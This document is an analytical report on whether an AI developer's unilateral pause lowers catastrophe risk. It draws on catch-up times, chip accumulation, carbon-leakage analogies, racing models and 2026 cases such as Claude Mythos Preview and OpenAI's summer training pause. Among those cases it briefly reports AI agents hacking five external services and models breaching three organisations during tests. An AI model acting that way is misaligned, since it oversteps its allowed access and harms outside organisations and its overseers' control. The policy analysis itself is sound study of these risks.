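| Follower's initial progress from diffusion | Own research relative to the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
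| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The follower in the last row needs less than six months because it has as much compute as the leader has now, while the leader made the same progress with less. Gan's main case, in the first row, represents a foreign rival whose own research is equivalent to using 1.7% of the leader's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to each other than that. If either paused, the lower rows would probably be the better guide, and the other might need little longer than the raw lead to catch up.

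### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A paused developer can keep installing chips, so it moves faster when it restarts. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. Research capacity then doubles every year. At full speed, the leader completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, as in Gan's model of competing developers. If it pauses for P months at the start, it still has to do the same total amount of research, and it finishes in month T, where

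2^(T/12) = 2^(P/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1.

A 12-month pause moves the finish from month 18 to month 23.2, a net delay of 5.2 months. A 36-month pause moves it to month 39.6, because the leader then does 18 months of work in 3.6 months. On the same assumptions, a six-month pause delays the finish by 2.4 months if it comes at the start, but by about 4.5 months if it begins in month 12, because less work then remains for the extra chips to speed up.

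The simple rule therefore errs in both directions. Diffusion allows a leader to pause for longer than its lead without being overtaken, but the chips the leader accumulates cancel part of the delay. How much depends on whether investors keep paying for them. Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed but acknowledges that a slower pace could change the incentive to invest.

The model also treats a fast restart rather favorably. It assumes that the hazard from training depends on how far capability increases, not how fast, and a fast restart means fewer months of exposure at each capability level. Critics who worry about compute overhang think a fast restart is more dangerous. If they are right, the model overstates the benefit of a long pause.

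### A lone pause in Gan's model

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 80% when the follower is six months behind and both sides go at full speed. The leader can pause for at most twelve months without being overtaken. If it moves its compute from capability research to safety research during those months, the probability falls to 29%. If it instead uses all its compute to serve customers, the probability falls only to 71%, so most of the benefit comes from the safety research. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

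The best time to start a pause depends on how long the whole transition would last. In the 18-month version, the leader should pause immediately. If the transition takes 36 months at full speed, the best lone pause starts in month 14.8 and lowers the probability from 87% to 49%. A real leader would have to choose a date without knowing how long the transition would last.

Both results depend on Gan's stated assumption that the first side to complete the transition ends the danger from both, for instance by using its AI for defence. If the follower's hazard instead continues until the follower finishes too, the lone pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%. The model also gives the follower a fixed programme, so it leaves out any decision to speed up or slow down in response.

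Even a follower that takes over none of the leader's work can make restraint harmful. Suppose the leader slows down whenever its monthly hazard reaches a ceiling. This lowers the probability of catastrophe on the leader's own frontier from 75% to 65%, but with the follower racing, it raises the global probability from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader near the end, when systems are most dangerous, which postpones the finish and lets the follower catch up at high capability. The follower's contribution rises from 13 percentage points to 47. If the leader instead spreads its slowdown over the whole period, using 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout, the global probability is 41%.

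Accumulating compute also affects agreements between the two sides. If both pause, the capability gap stays fixed, but the follower keeps adding chips and could catch up faster if it secretly resumed. It could catch the paused leader in 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years. Monitoring therefore has to detect a breach sooner as the pause continues, which costs more. In Gan's worked example, which uses invented payoffs for each country, the agreement is worth its monitoring cost to both countries until month 18.9. Halving the cost extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

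### Where the restrained work could go

How much of the work other developers replace depends on what happens to the restrained developer's customers, chips, staff and investment. These move at different speeds, and the evidence on all four is indirect.

Customers can move fastest, since several companies sell models of similar quality. PYMNTS's weekly summary from November 2026 lists new models from Anthropic, Meta, Thinking Machines Lab and Baidu. But a developer that only stops training can keep selling its existing models, and its customers have reason to leave only gradually, as those models fall behind. A rival can serve the customers who leave with a model it has already built, so their move adds to the danger from use but not, at first, to the danger from training.

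Customers who switch to a rival may slow its research for a while. Developers divide one stock of chips among customers, capability research and safety research, so a rival that is short of chips has to take some from research to serve the new customers. Later, the rival can use the extra revenue to buy more chips and speed up its research. An estimate that covers a few weeks could therefore show less displacement than one that covers two years.

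Chips move only if the developer gives them up or stops buying them. When it stops buying, the price falls slightly, other buyers purchase more and manufacturers produce less. If other buyers take D more chips for each dollar the price falls, and manufacturers make S fewer, the other buyers end up with

D / (D + S)

of the chips the developer would have bought. When factories run at full capacity whatever the price, S is zero and others take every chip. When manufacturers can easily adjust production, S is large and others take few. The supply of advanced chips is hard to change within a year, so the share is probably high for a short pause and lower for a permanent exit. Some of those chips would go to buyers with no part in frontier development, which reduces the share that matters.

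Staff have sometimes been willing to move in large numbers. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to join Microsoft in protest at the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. But researchers who support a pause, like those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", might not want to continue the same work for a rival.

Two newer teams show how much experienced staff can rebuild. Meta's best model in April 2025 was 11.6 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, a lag of about ten months. Meta then recruited heavily from rivals for a new laboratory, whose first model was six points behind in April 2026, a lag of about five months. An earlier edition of the scores puts the second gap at only 2.6 points. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff founded in early 2025, released a model in July 2026 that matched GPT-5, the leading model eleven months earlier.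 Both companies also spent a great deal on compute, so their staff were only part of the reason for these results. The examples suggest that displaced researchers can restore much of their former capability in a year or two, but would contribute little during a pause of a few weeks.

Investors can fund competing developers. Microsoft, for years OpenAI's main backer, agreed in 2025 to invest in Anthropic as well. But money withdrawn from one developer might not go to another, because investors could take the developer's restraint as a sign that the whole industry faces tighter limits and lower profits.

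### Displacement share and relative danger

The displacement share, d, is the fraction of the restrained activity that reappears at other developers. The relative danger, r, is the hazard per unit of activity at those developers, divided by the hazard per unit at the restrained one. If a developer removes a hazard of h from its own work, the displaced work adds back d × r × h. The total hazard therefore changes by

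−h(1 − dr).

Restraint lowers the risk when dr is below 1 and raises it when dr is above 1. Substituting the net reduction in hazard, h(1 − dr), into the earlier formula for one developer's effect gives an averted probability of exp(−H) × (exp(h(1 − dr)) − 1), where H is the total baseline hazard.

If rivals' work is as dangerous as the work the restrained developer gave up, restraint can increase the total risk only if rivals add more work than the developer gave up. If their work is twice as dangerous, restraint increases the risk once they replace more than half of what was given up. If their work is safer, restraint reduces the risk even if they replace all of it.

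A developer that holds back voluntarily is probably more careful than average, which is a reason to expect r to be above 1. But rivals further behind may do the same kind of work with less capable systems, which would lower r. Developers are also poor judges of their own relative safety, since each has an interest in finding its rivals less safe.

A single displacement share can hide a large difference between training and use. Suppose all the customers move to rivals but none of the training does. Restraint then raises the total hazard only if the extra danger from use exceeds the danger the developer removed by not training. Under Gan's equal split of the hazard between training and use, the rivals' systems would have to be more than twice as dangerous in use as the developer's for restraint to raise the total.

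This calculation covers work that moves because customers, chips, staff or money move. Rivals may also speed up or slow down because the competition has changed, as they can in Gan's companion model of racing companies. An estimate has to add that effect without counting the same work twice.

### Carbon leakage

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one group of countries limits its carbon emissions, some of them may reappear elsewhere. Economists call this leakage and measure it as the increase in emissions outside the group divided by the reduction inside it. If a group cuts 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 million, the leakage rate is 14% and the world emits 86 million tonnes less.

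Most estimates come from running computer models of the world economy with and without the policy. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 studies. The estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. The mean was 6% where the policy also charged imports for their carbon.

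The models include two main routes for leakage. Factories in countries without limits may win business from those that face higher costs. The limits also reduce demand for fossil fuels, which lowers their world price and encourages other countries to burn more. This second route works like the market for chips. Leakage is higher if fuel producers maintain their output when the price falls. Estimated leakage also rises if buyers switch easily between domestic and foreign goods, and falls if more countries join the policy.

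A few results lie far outside the usual range. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) modeled energy-intensive industries that could relocate and benefit from larger-scale production. In the most extreme case, leakage reached 130%, so the policy increased world emissions. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence in observed trade flows that Europe's carbon market had caused leakage. However, carbon prices were low for much of the period, and many manufacturers received free permits.

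Using 14% as the displacement share for AI would be a mistake. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so if the restrained activity is emitting carbon, the leakage rate is the displacement share, d, and the relative danger, r, is 1. If the activity is making steel, the leakage rate already includes how dirty the foreign plants are and corresponds to the product dr. AI danger has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, so anyone making an estimate has to find r separately.

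Steel is also expensive to ship and a new steelworks takes years to build, while a customer can often switch to another AI model by changing a few lines of software. This suggests that displacement is faster and more complete in AI, at least for the use of models. Because there are few frontier developers, the outcome could depend on whether one particular rival has spare chips, which makes an economy-wide average a poor guide.

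Other differences point the opposite way. Two developers often train similar models at the same time, so if one stops, nobody needs to repeat its training run to serve the market. The leader's pause can also slow its rivals by giving them fewer ideas to use, whereas a steelworks that closes usually takes little useful knowledge away from its competitors. Carbon leakage concerns amounts of emissions, while part of the danger from AI depends on when a capability first exists. Rivals might eventually replace all of the restrained work but reach a capability several months later than the leader would have.

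## How rivals change their own pace

Even if none of the restrained developer's work moves to its rivals, those rivals may change their own pace in reaction. Economists study such reactions by working out each rival's best response, which is the choice that serves it best given what the restrained developer does. That may be to speed up, carry on as before or slow down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that an actor can influence whether its opponent races, through cooperation or deterrence. They reject the argument that the actors face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other actor does, so one actor's restraint leaves the other's pace unchanged. People who call unilateral restraint pointless often assume, as that argument does, that rivals will carry on.

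In the three-developer example, an exit would avert the 14.7 points already calculated if the two rivals kept the same pace. The true figure may be higher or lower, depending on the rivals' best responses.

### Partial offsets in climate economics

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model, in which each country cuts its emissions until cutting another tonne would cost it as much as it would gain. Another tonne is worth less the more the world has already cut, so when one country cuts more, the others cut less.

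Their reaction has a slope of

B″ / (C″ − B″),

where B″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit of cuts changes as total cuts grow, and C″ is the rate at which a country's marginal cost rises. Since B″ is negative and C″ positive, the slope lies between −1 and 0. If marginal cost rises twice as fast as marginal benefit falls, the slope is −1/3. An extra cut of 9 million tonnes in one country then leads another to cut 3 million tonnes less, and the world gains 6 million. This has the same effect on the total as a displacement share of one third.

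Hoel also found that total emissions could rise. A slope between −1 and 0 cannot cause this by itself, but total emissions can rise if the countries later negotiate. *Unilateral Participation*, part of an assessment by the UN's climate panel (IPCC), cites related work by Buchholz and Konrad in which a country gains bargaining power by raising its emissions before the talks. An AI developer that expects a common rule might likewise speed up beforehand if it thinks the rule will start from each developer's current pace.

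Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, later reached a less pessimistic result by adding international trade. They split a country's best response into free-riding, leakage and the effect of changes in its income. These can work against each other, so a country's best response to a foreign emissions cut may be to cut its own emissions.

Brandt added private information. Suppose one country learns that cutting emissions is cheaper than everyone thought, and that costs are similar abroad. It cannot prove this with words, but making a cut that would be foolish if costs were high may persuade other countries to cut more too. Brandt (2013) later reached a similar result for a country that knows the damage from emissions is high. A developer that stops after an alarming internal test could persuade its rivals of the danger in the same way, because stopping is expensive.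 The signal is weaker if they suspect it stopped for another reason, such as a shortage of chips.

Brandt also argues that a country that acts alone has probably overestimated how strongly others will respond, because the country that acts tends to be the one with the highest estimate. Likewise, if several developers consider a pause and only the one most hopeful about its rivals' reaction goes ahead, its forecast is likely to be too favorable.

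### Racing for a commercial prize

AI developers may gain a great deal from being first, whereas a country in an emissions model gains nothing from emitting before its neighbors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this incentive. Its teams give up safety for speed because arriving first is valuable, and the danger can grow if they know too much about one another's progress (summarised in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Each team chooses only once, so none can see a rival hold back and then adjust.

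Gan's model of competing developers calculates how rivals adjust. Each developer chooses a research share, the fraction of its compute that it spends on capability research, and keeps it for the whole transition. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. A developer's payoff is

U = exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the chance that the industry avoids a catastrophe, which would wipe out every developer's stake. T is the month when the developer completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, so a later arrival is worth slightly less. B is the value of the business the developer keeps whether or not it leads the market. Π is an extra prize for the market leader, and p is the developer's chance of winning it.

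That chance depends on arrival dates. For developer n,

pₙ = exp(−κTₙ) / Σ exp(−κTₘ),

where the sum runs over all developers and κ measures how much a head start counts. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month. A developer that arrives a year before two level rivals then wins with a probability of 55%, compared with a third if all three are level. It can still lose because customers may switch to a later model.

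To decide whether to take one more month, a developer compares the danger it avoids with the money it gives up. Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in cumulative hazard when the whole industry takes one more month. One of three equal developers acting alone gets only a third of that reduction. It also loses 0.25% of its expected stake through discounting and about 1.7 percentage points of its chance of winning. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times B, which makes each developer's expected stake 2B, so the lower chance of winning reduces that stake by 2.5%. The developer therefore accepts the delay only if a third of the value of a month is at least the total loss of 2.75%, so the value of a month must be at least 8.3%.

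Under a common rule, everyone arrives a month later and nobody's chance of winning changes. The industry loses only the 0.25% from discounting and gets the full reduction in hazard. It accepts another month of delay whenever that reduction is worth at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

Racing developers use 50% of their compute for capability research, complete the transition in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, which excludes losses to everyone else, cuts the research share to 0.06%, lengthens the transition to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. If the rule may delay completion by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the risk is 47%.

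Gan also removes the race for the prize and, separately, each developer's neglect of the hazard it imposes on others. Removing the race first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the neglect closes only 39%. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, is 65%.

Gan chose κ, rather than observing it, so that the equilibrium research share would be 50%. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the neglected hazard do not explain. Real developers might race for other reasons, such as believing that the danger is small. A rival with that belief would have little reason to change its pace when another developer holds back.

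### Why the size of the prize matters

In Hoel's model, one country's cut makes other countries' cuts less valuable, but Gan's model has no equivalent effect. When one developer slows down, its rivals are more likely to survive, so their own caution becomes more valuable because they have more to protect. But they are also more likely to keep any profit they make from speed. The value of caution and the value of speed increase in the same proportion, so the slowdown changes the rivals' best response only through its effect on the contest for the prize.

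A rival's gain from arriving a month earlier, as a fraction of its stake, is

κ × Πp(1 − p) / (B + Πp).

When one of three equal developers falls far behind, each rival's chance of winning rises from a third towards a half. A month's head start then raises that chance by more than before, which encourages the rivals to speed up. But each rival also expects to win more often, so its stake is larger and the same gain is a smaller fraction of it. If the prize is three times B, the gain from a month's head start falls from 2.5% of the stake to 2.25%, and the rivals slow down.

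If the restrained developer slows only slightly, the rivals slow down when

Π / B > N(N − 2),

where N is the number of developers. They speed up when Π/B is smaller. With two developers the right-hand side is zero, so the single rival always slows down. With three it is 3, and with four it is 8.

Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize of exactly three times B. This puts it on the boundary, where a small slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others. It falls there by accident, because Gan had to assume the size of the prize, since the observed speed of a race determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of the industry's value.

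The boundary moves if the developer drops out. Comparing the formula at a third and at a half shows that the two rivals then slow down if the prize is worth more than B and speed up if it is worth less. If the prize is worth twice B, they would speed up slightly after a small slowdown by the developer but slow down after its exit. If the prize is worth half B, the developer's exit would raise their gain from a month's head start by 5%.

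Estimating whether rivals will speed up or slow down therefore requires judging how much more the market leader will be worth than its competitors. If customers switch easily and several companies can prosper, leading is worth little extra, and restraint may make rivals go faster. If one company takes most of the market, rivals compete harder to begin with but are more likely to slow down when one competitor drops out.

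### When one of three developers slows down

Gan calculates what happens when one developer commits to a lower research share and the other two choose their best responses. If that developer cuts its share to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves.

The fall in risk can be split between the developer's own slowing and its rivals' slowing. Under the common rule, the three developers have a total hazard of 0.060, or 0.020 each. If only one slows down and the others stay at 0.462 each, the total is 0.944 and the risk is 61.1%. The developer's own slowing therefore lowers the risk by about 14 points, slightly less than the 14.7 points from an exit. The remaining fall of about 4 points comes from its rivals. The table shows the same split for Gan's two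 milder cases.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk | Points from its own slowing | Points from rivals' slowing | Risk if the rule binds all three | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 14 | 4 | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 8.5 | 1.5 | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 6 | 1 | 52% | 30% |

The developer and its rivals together remove about 41% of the hazard that the common rule would remove. This is more than the 27% result because, when the risk is this high, removing that hazard lowers the probability by a smaller share.

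The rivals cut their research share by nearly a third, but their combined hazard falls by only about a tenth because their growing computing power makes up for much of the cut.

The rivals' response is also sensitive to small errors. On Gan's formula, the first developer's near-withdrawal lowers their hurdle for another month of delay from 8.3% to about 7.6%. This small change moves them from 50% to 35% because the value of a month hardly varies over that range. A modest error in the assumed hazard could therefore change the 4 points considerably. The 14 points are more reliable because they depend only on the hazard that the developer removes from its own work.

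The rivals would have to raise their combined hazard by 48% to cancel those 14 points. Gan's model caps the research share at 95%, and three developers at that cap have a risk of 81%. If the two rivals went to the cap while the first slowed to 0.06%, the total risk would be about 68%, still 7 points below the baseline. In the model, therefore, the rivals cannot make this restraint harmful just by speeding up.

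Rivals can raise the total risk above its level without any restraint if they cut safety research. If they reduce it from 5% of their compute to 1.25%, which slows their safety learning by a quarter, and also race at the cap, the total risk on Gan's figures would be about 78%, or 3 points higher than without restraint. Gan holds safety spending fixed, so this is not a best response in the model, but it is the kind of behavior that worried Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. An estimate should consider how rivals change their safety research as well as how fast they train new models.

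### A lower risk, and where the calibration breaks

Gan repeats the calculation for a full-speed risk of 25%. Racing developers then accept another month of delay only if it is worth at least 1.7%, about seven times the threshold under a common rule. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so racing adds 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier calculation. The race for the prize also accounts for a smaller share of the gap, 44% when averaged over the two orders.

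Gan does not report a unilateral case at a total risk of 25%, but a rough one can be calculated from the formulas. If one developer slows to the new common-rule share of 0.72%, its own hazard falls from 0.096 to about 0.013 and the total risk falls to 18.5%. This averts 6.5 points of harm, or 31% of the common rule's gain. The rivals would hardly react, because in this version a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds by only about 1.1, versus 2.5 in the baseline. The slowdown raises each rival's chance of winning only from 33% to about 36%, and each rival gains almost as much from speed as before. The rivals' 4 points in the main case therefore depend on the high assumed risk as well as the assumed prize.

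The calibration fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. The value of a month at a research share of 50% is then under 0.75%, which is too low to restrain developers even if they have no prize to race for. They would choose a share above 50%, so no value of κ can make 50% their choice. The survey medians of 5% and 10% are both below 11.8%. Anyone who accepts those medians cannot use Gan's racing results without a new explanation of why developers don't race even harder.

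The calibration also fails if the full-speed transition takes less than about 13 months. In a shorter transition, the same danger falls within fewer months, so each extra month spent near dangerous systems adds more danger and delay is worth less. At nine months, a developer whose rivals spend 50% on research does best either by almost stopping or by racing at the cap. If Gan instead keeps κ at its baseline value, all three developers race at 95%.

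Slowing down also fails to reduce risk at any value of κ if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having powerful systems in use, because it then adds months of exposure. The same is true if the risk left after a 12-month pause at the start would be above about 49%. Gan assumes it would be 40%, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project.

### A leader that waits for safety to catch up

The developers in Gan's model choose a pace and keep it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. As safety research and institutions improve, the safe level of capability rises at a constant speed g, which is between zero and the firms' top speed of one. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is above this level, and the risk stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above it.

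In this model the hazard depends only on the leading firm, whereas in Gan's model a second developer at the same level doubles the danger. A follower adds no danger here until it overtakes the leader, so if the leader pauses, the follower can race to catch up without increasing the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In one, both firms race at top speed forever. In the other, which they call pacing, the follower races until it has caught up, while the leader races to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safe level and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are even, they wait for safety to catch up if they are not too far above the safe level, then advance together as fast as safety improves. Otherwise they race, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and expose them to danger for too long.

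Which pattern survives depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safe level worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. If α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, there are three cases:

- When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and pacing forever is not.
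- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get if both race instead of keeping to the safe pace. When the hazard is below this limit, they prefer both racing to both keeping the safe pace, so they have no reason to keep an agreement to slow down. This result covers strategies that depend only on the current position. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, they race forever even when each can reward or punish the other's past behavior. When the hazard is above the upper limit, the leader gains by slowing to the safe pace for a while, even if its rival never stops racing.

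The effect of restraint is hardest to predict when the effective hazard lies between the limits. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts at the safe level, slightly ahead of its rival, and slows down until the rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both firms stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. The two cases have the same firms, profits and dangers and differ only in what the firms expect of each other, so no estimate of costs and hazards could show which would happen.

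The two models also differ on how safety research affects pace. In Gan's model, when safety research is 25% more productive, developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's, faster safety progress favors pacing, because firms that keep to the safe level sacrifice less growth when that level moves faster. A restrained developer that publishes useful safety work could therefore make its rivals faster or slower, depending on whether they respond by taking on more speed or by keeping to the safe pace, which the work would raise.

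Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's rival sees a new capability only when the firm deploys the model, after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of progress at racing speed. At intermediate levels of risk, firms keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag, which would help a developer that holds back find out whether its rivals are doing the same.

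Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two countries that each choose between racing and pausing. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the countries are nearly level and do not fear a catastrophe much, both race. When they fear it enough, both pause. At intermediate levels of fear, each may want to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. In this last case, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, the follower doesn't intend to stop when it draws level, but an outside observer couldn't tell the two apart until that point.

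### Promises by a single developer

A developer might promise how far it will hold back. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies two promises for a single frontier developer. One caps its monthly hazard at about 1%. The other requires it to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as hazardous as the cap allows. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the developer would need at least 17.2 months of it, using all its compute, to bring the hazard down to the cap. The developer has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay, so it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. The research would have to be more productive than that, because the developer also needs compute to build the model.

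The developer can keep both promises by doing only safety research at first, then following the full-speed schedule after a delay. Because compute has grown in the meantime, the developer needs a smaller fraction of it for capability research and can keep using the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, it leaves a risk of 8%. Customers also lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

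The paper does not model a rival. Instead it uses a 12-month limit on delay, based on the AI Futures Project's guess at how long a foreign rival would need to catch up with a halted frontier. If restraint made that rival speed up, so that the developer could delay by only 6 months, safety research would have to be at least 72% as productive as assumed. If the rival slowed down and allowed 18 months, 48% would be enough. A developer therefore needs to estimate its rivals' response to know which promises it can keep, and an estimate that uses the 8% should not treat that response as already included.

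### How far to trust the models

Gan assumes fixed research shares, which leaves out much of what a real rival would do. A company whose competitor announces a six-month pause can continue for a month, see whether the pause holds and then decide what to do, or it can race until the competitor resumes work. Gan acknowledges that the results could change if strategies changed over time and competitors could observe each other's leads. Fudenberg and Koh allow for both, but their model has only two firms and assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

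None of the models combines all the effects needed for an estimate. In Gan's leader–follower model, one developer is ahead and its ideas spread to the follower, but the follower cannot change its pace. In the racing model, rivals can choose their pace, but they start level and learn nothing from one another. When a leader pauses, a rival might want to speed up but be unable to because it gets fewer ideas from the leader.

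The number of developers is also fixed. If a new company took the restrained developer's place and was just as dangerous, the 14 points from the developer's own slowing would disappear. Gan does compare industries of different sizes, and finds that two developers spend 11% of their compute on capability research while four spend 95%. But Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant for any given research share, so the 11% figure does not apply when one of three developers leaves. In that case, that developer's hazard is removed, and the remaining two slow only to about the 35% in the table.

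Both models also define a developer's interests narrowly. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the payoff, so a rival has no reason to compete for the restrained developer's customers. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that firms that cared about the wider losses would pace more readily. Leaders who fear for their own lives might therefore respond better to restraint than either model predicts, and leaders who think the danger is imaginary might respond worse.

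The 2026 models all come from working papers. Roussel and colleagues state that theirs has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports having checked the output. The main formulas are short enough for a reader to verify, and they reproduce the published hurdles. The inputs are the greater weakness, because the 75% risk, the size of the prize and the 50% research share are assumptions, and Gan did not fit κ to any observed change in a rival's pace after another developer held back.

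## What happened when developers held back

Few developers have ever held back, and most of the detailed evidence comes from 2026. The evidence shows fairly clearly what each developer withheld, for how long, and what rivals released in the meantime. An estimate of averted harm also depends on what would have happened if the developer had not held back, which is much less clear.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

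In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's caution therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months, and withholding the original for another two and a half months added little.

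OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2. The staged release may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous, in which case the delay prevented almost no harm, regardless of its length.

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November that year, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in AI. If an earlier release of Claude would have had the same effect, Anthropic's decision delayed that rush by a few months but did not prevent it. It also left OpenAI free to launch the first chatbot with a mass audience.

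### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of companies and software maintainers, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tried Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos on this test, since a difference of one success in so few attempts could easily be chance.

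If a pause delays a capability by the shorter of the pause and the developer's lead, Anthropic's restraint kept this level of skill off the market for at most those 16 days, no matter how much longer it withheld Mythos. Attackers may have had to wait longer. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse with each launch since February 2026, so a criminal would have had to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards or wait several months for an open-weight model.

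Defenders fixed many flaws in the interval. On 21 April, Mozilla released a new version of Firefox with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Repairing a flaw before attackers can find it permanently prevents any harm they would have done with it, even if the lead that made the repair possible lasts only two weeks. But Mozilla would have found some of the 271 anyway once it could use GPT-5.5, and many flaws remained. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found more serious ones in Firefox, although some of those may be in newer code.

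### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the restrictions the company imposed in response. OpenAI first suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release.

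OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer than two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued throughout, and OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research", so "two weeks" overstates the interruption to the company's research as a whole.

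During the same weeks, OpenAI slowed work on one model, Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after the announcement. Nobody outside the company can say how much of those four weeks was delay, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and would have spent some of the time on testing anyway.

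Rivals kept releasing models. 9to5Mac reported that xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. A frontier model takes months to prepare, so the decisions behind both releases almost certainly came before the break-in and were not reactions to OpenAI's pause. If a rival did respond by starting a larger training run in August, the resulting model would reach the public months later, and the pause's influence would be hard to separate from that of everything else that had happened in between.

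Anthropic also held back some work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its post of 31 August, disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic had its own reason for doing this and may not have been copying OpenAI. A month earlier, it had revealed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The two companies had similar accidents and took similar precautions, and a causal estimate should include this kind of correlation in its baseline.

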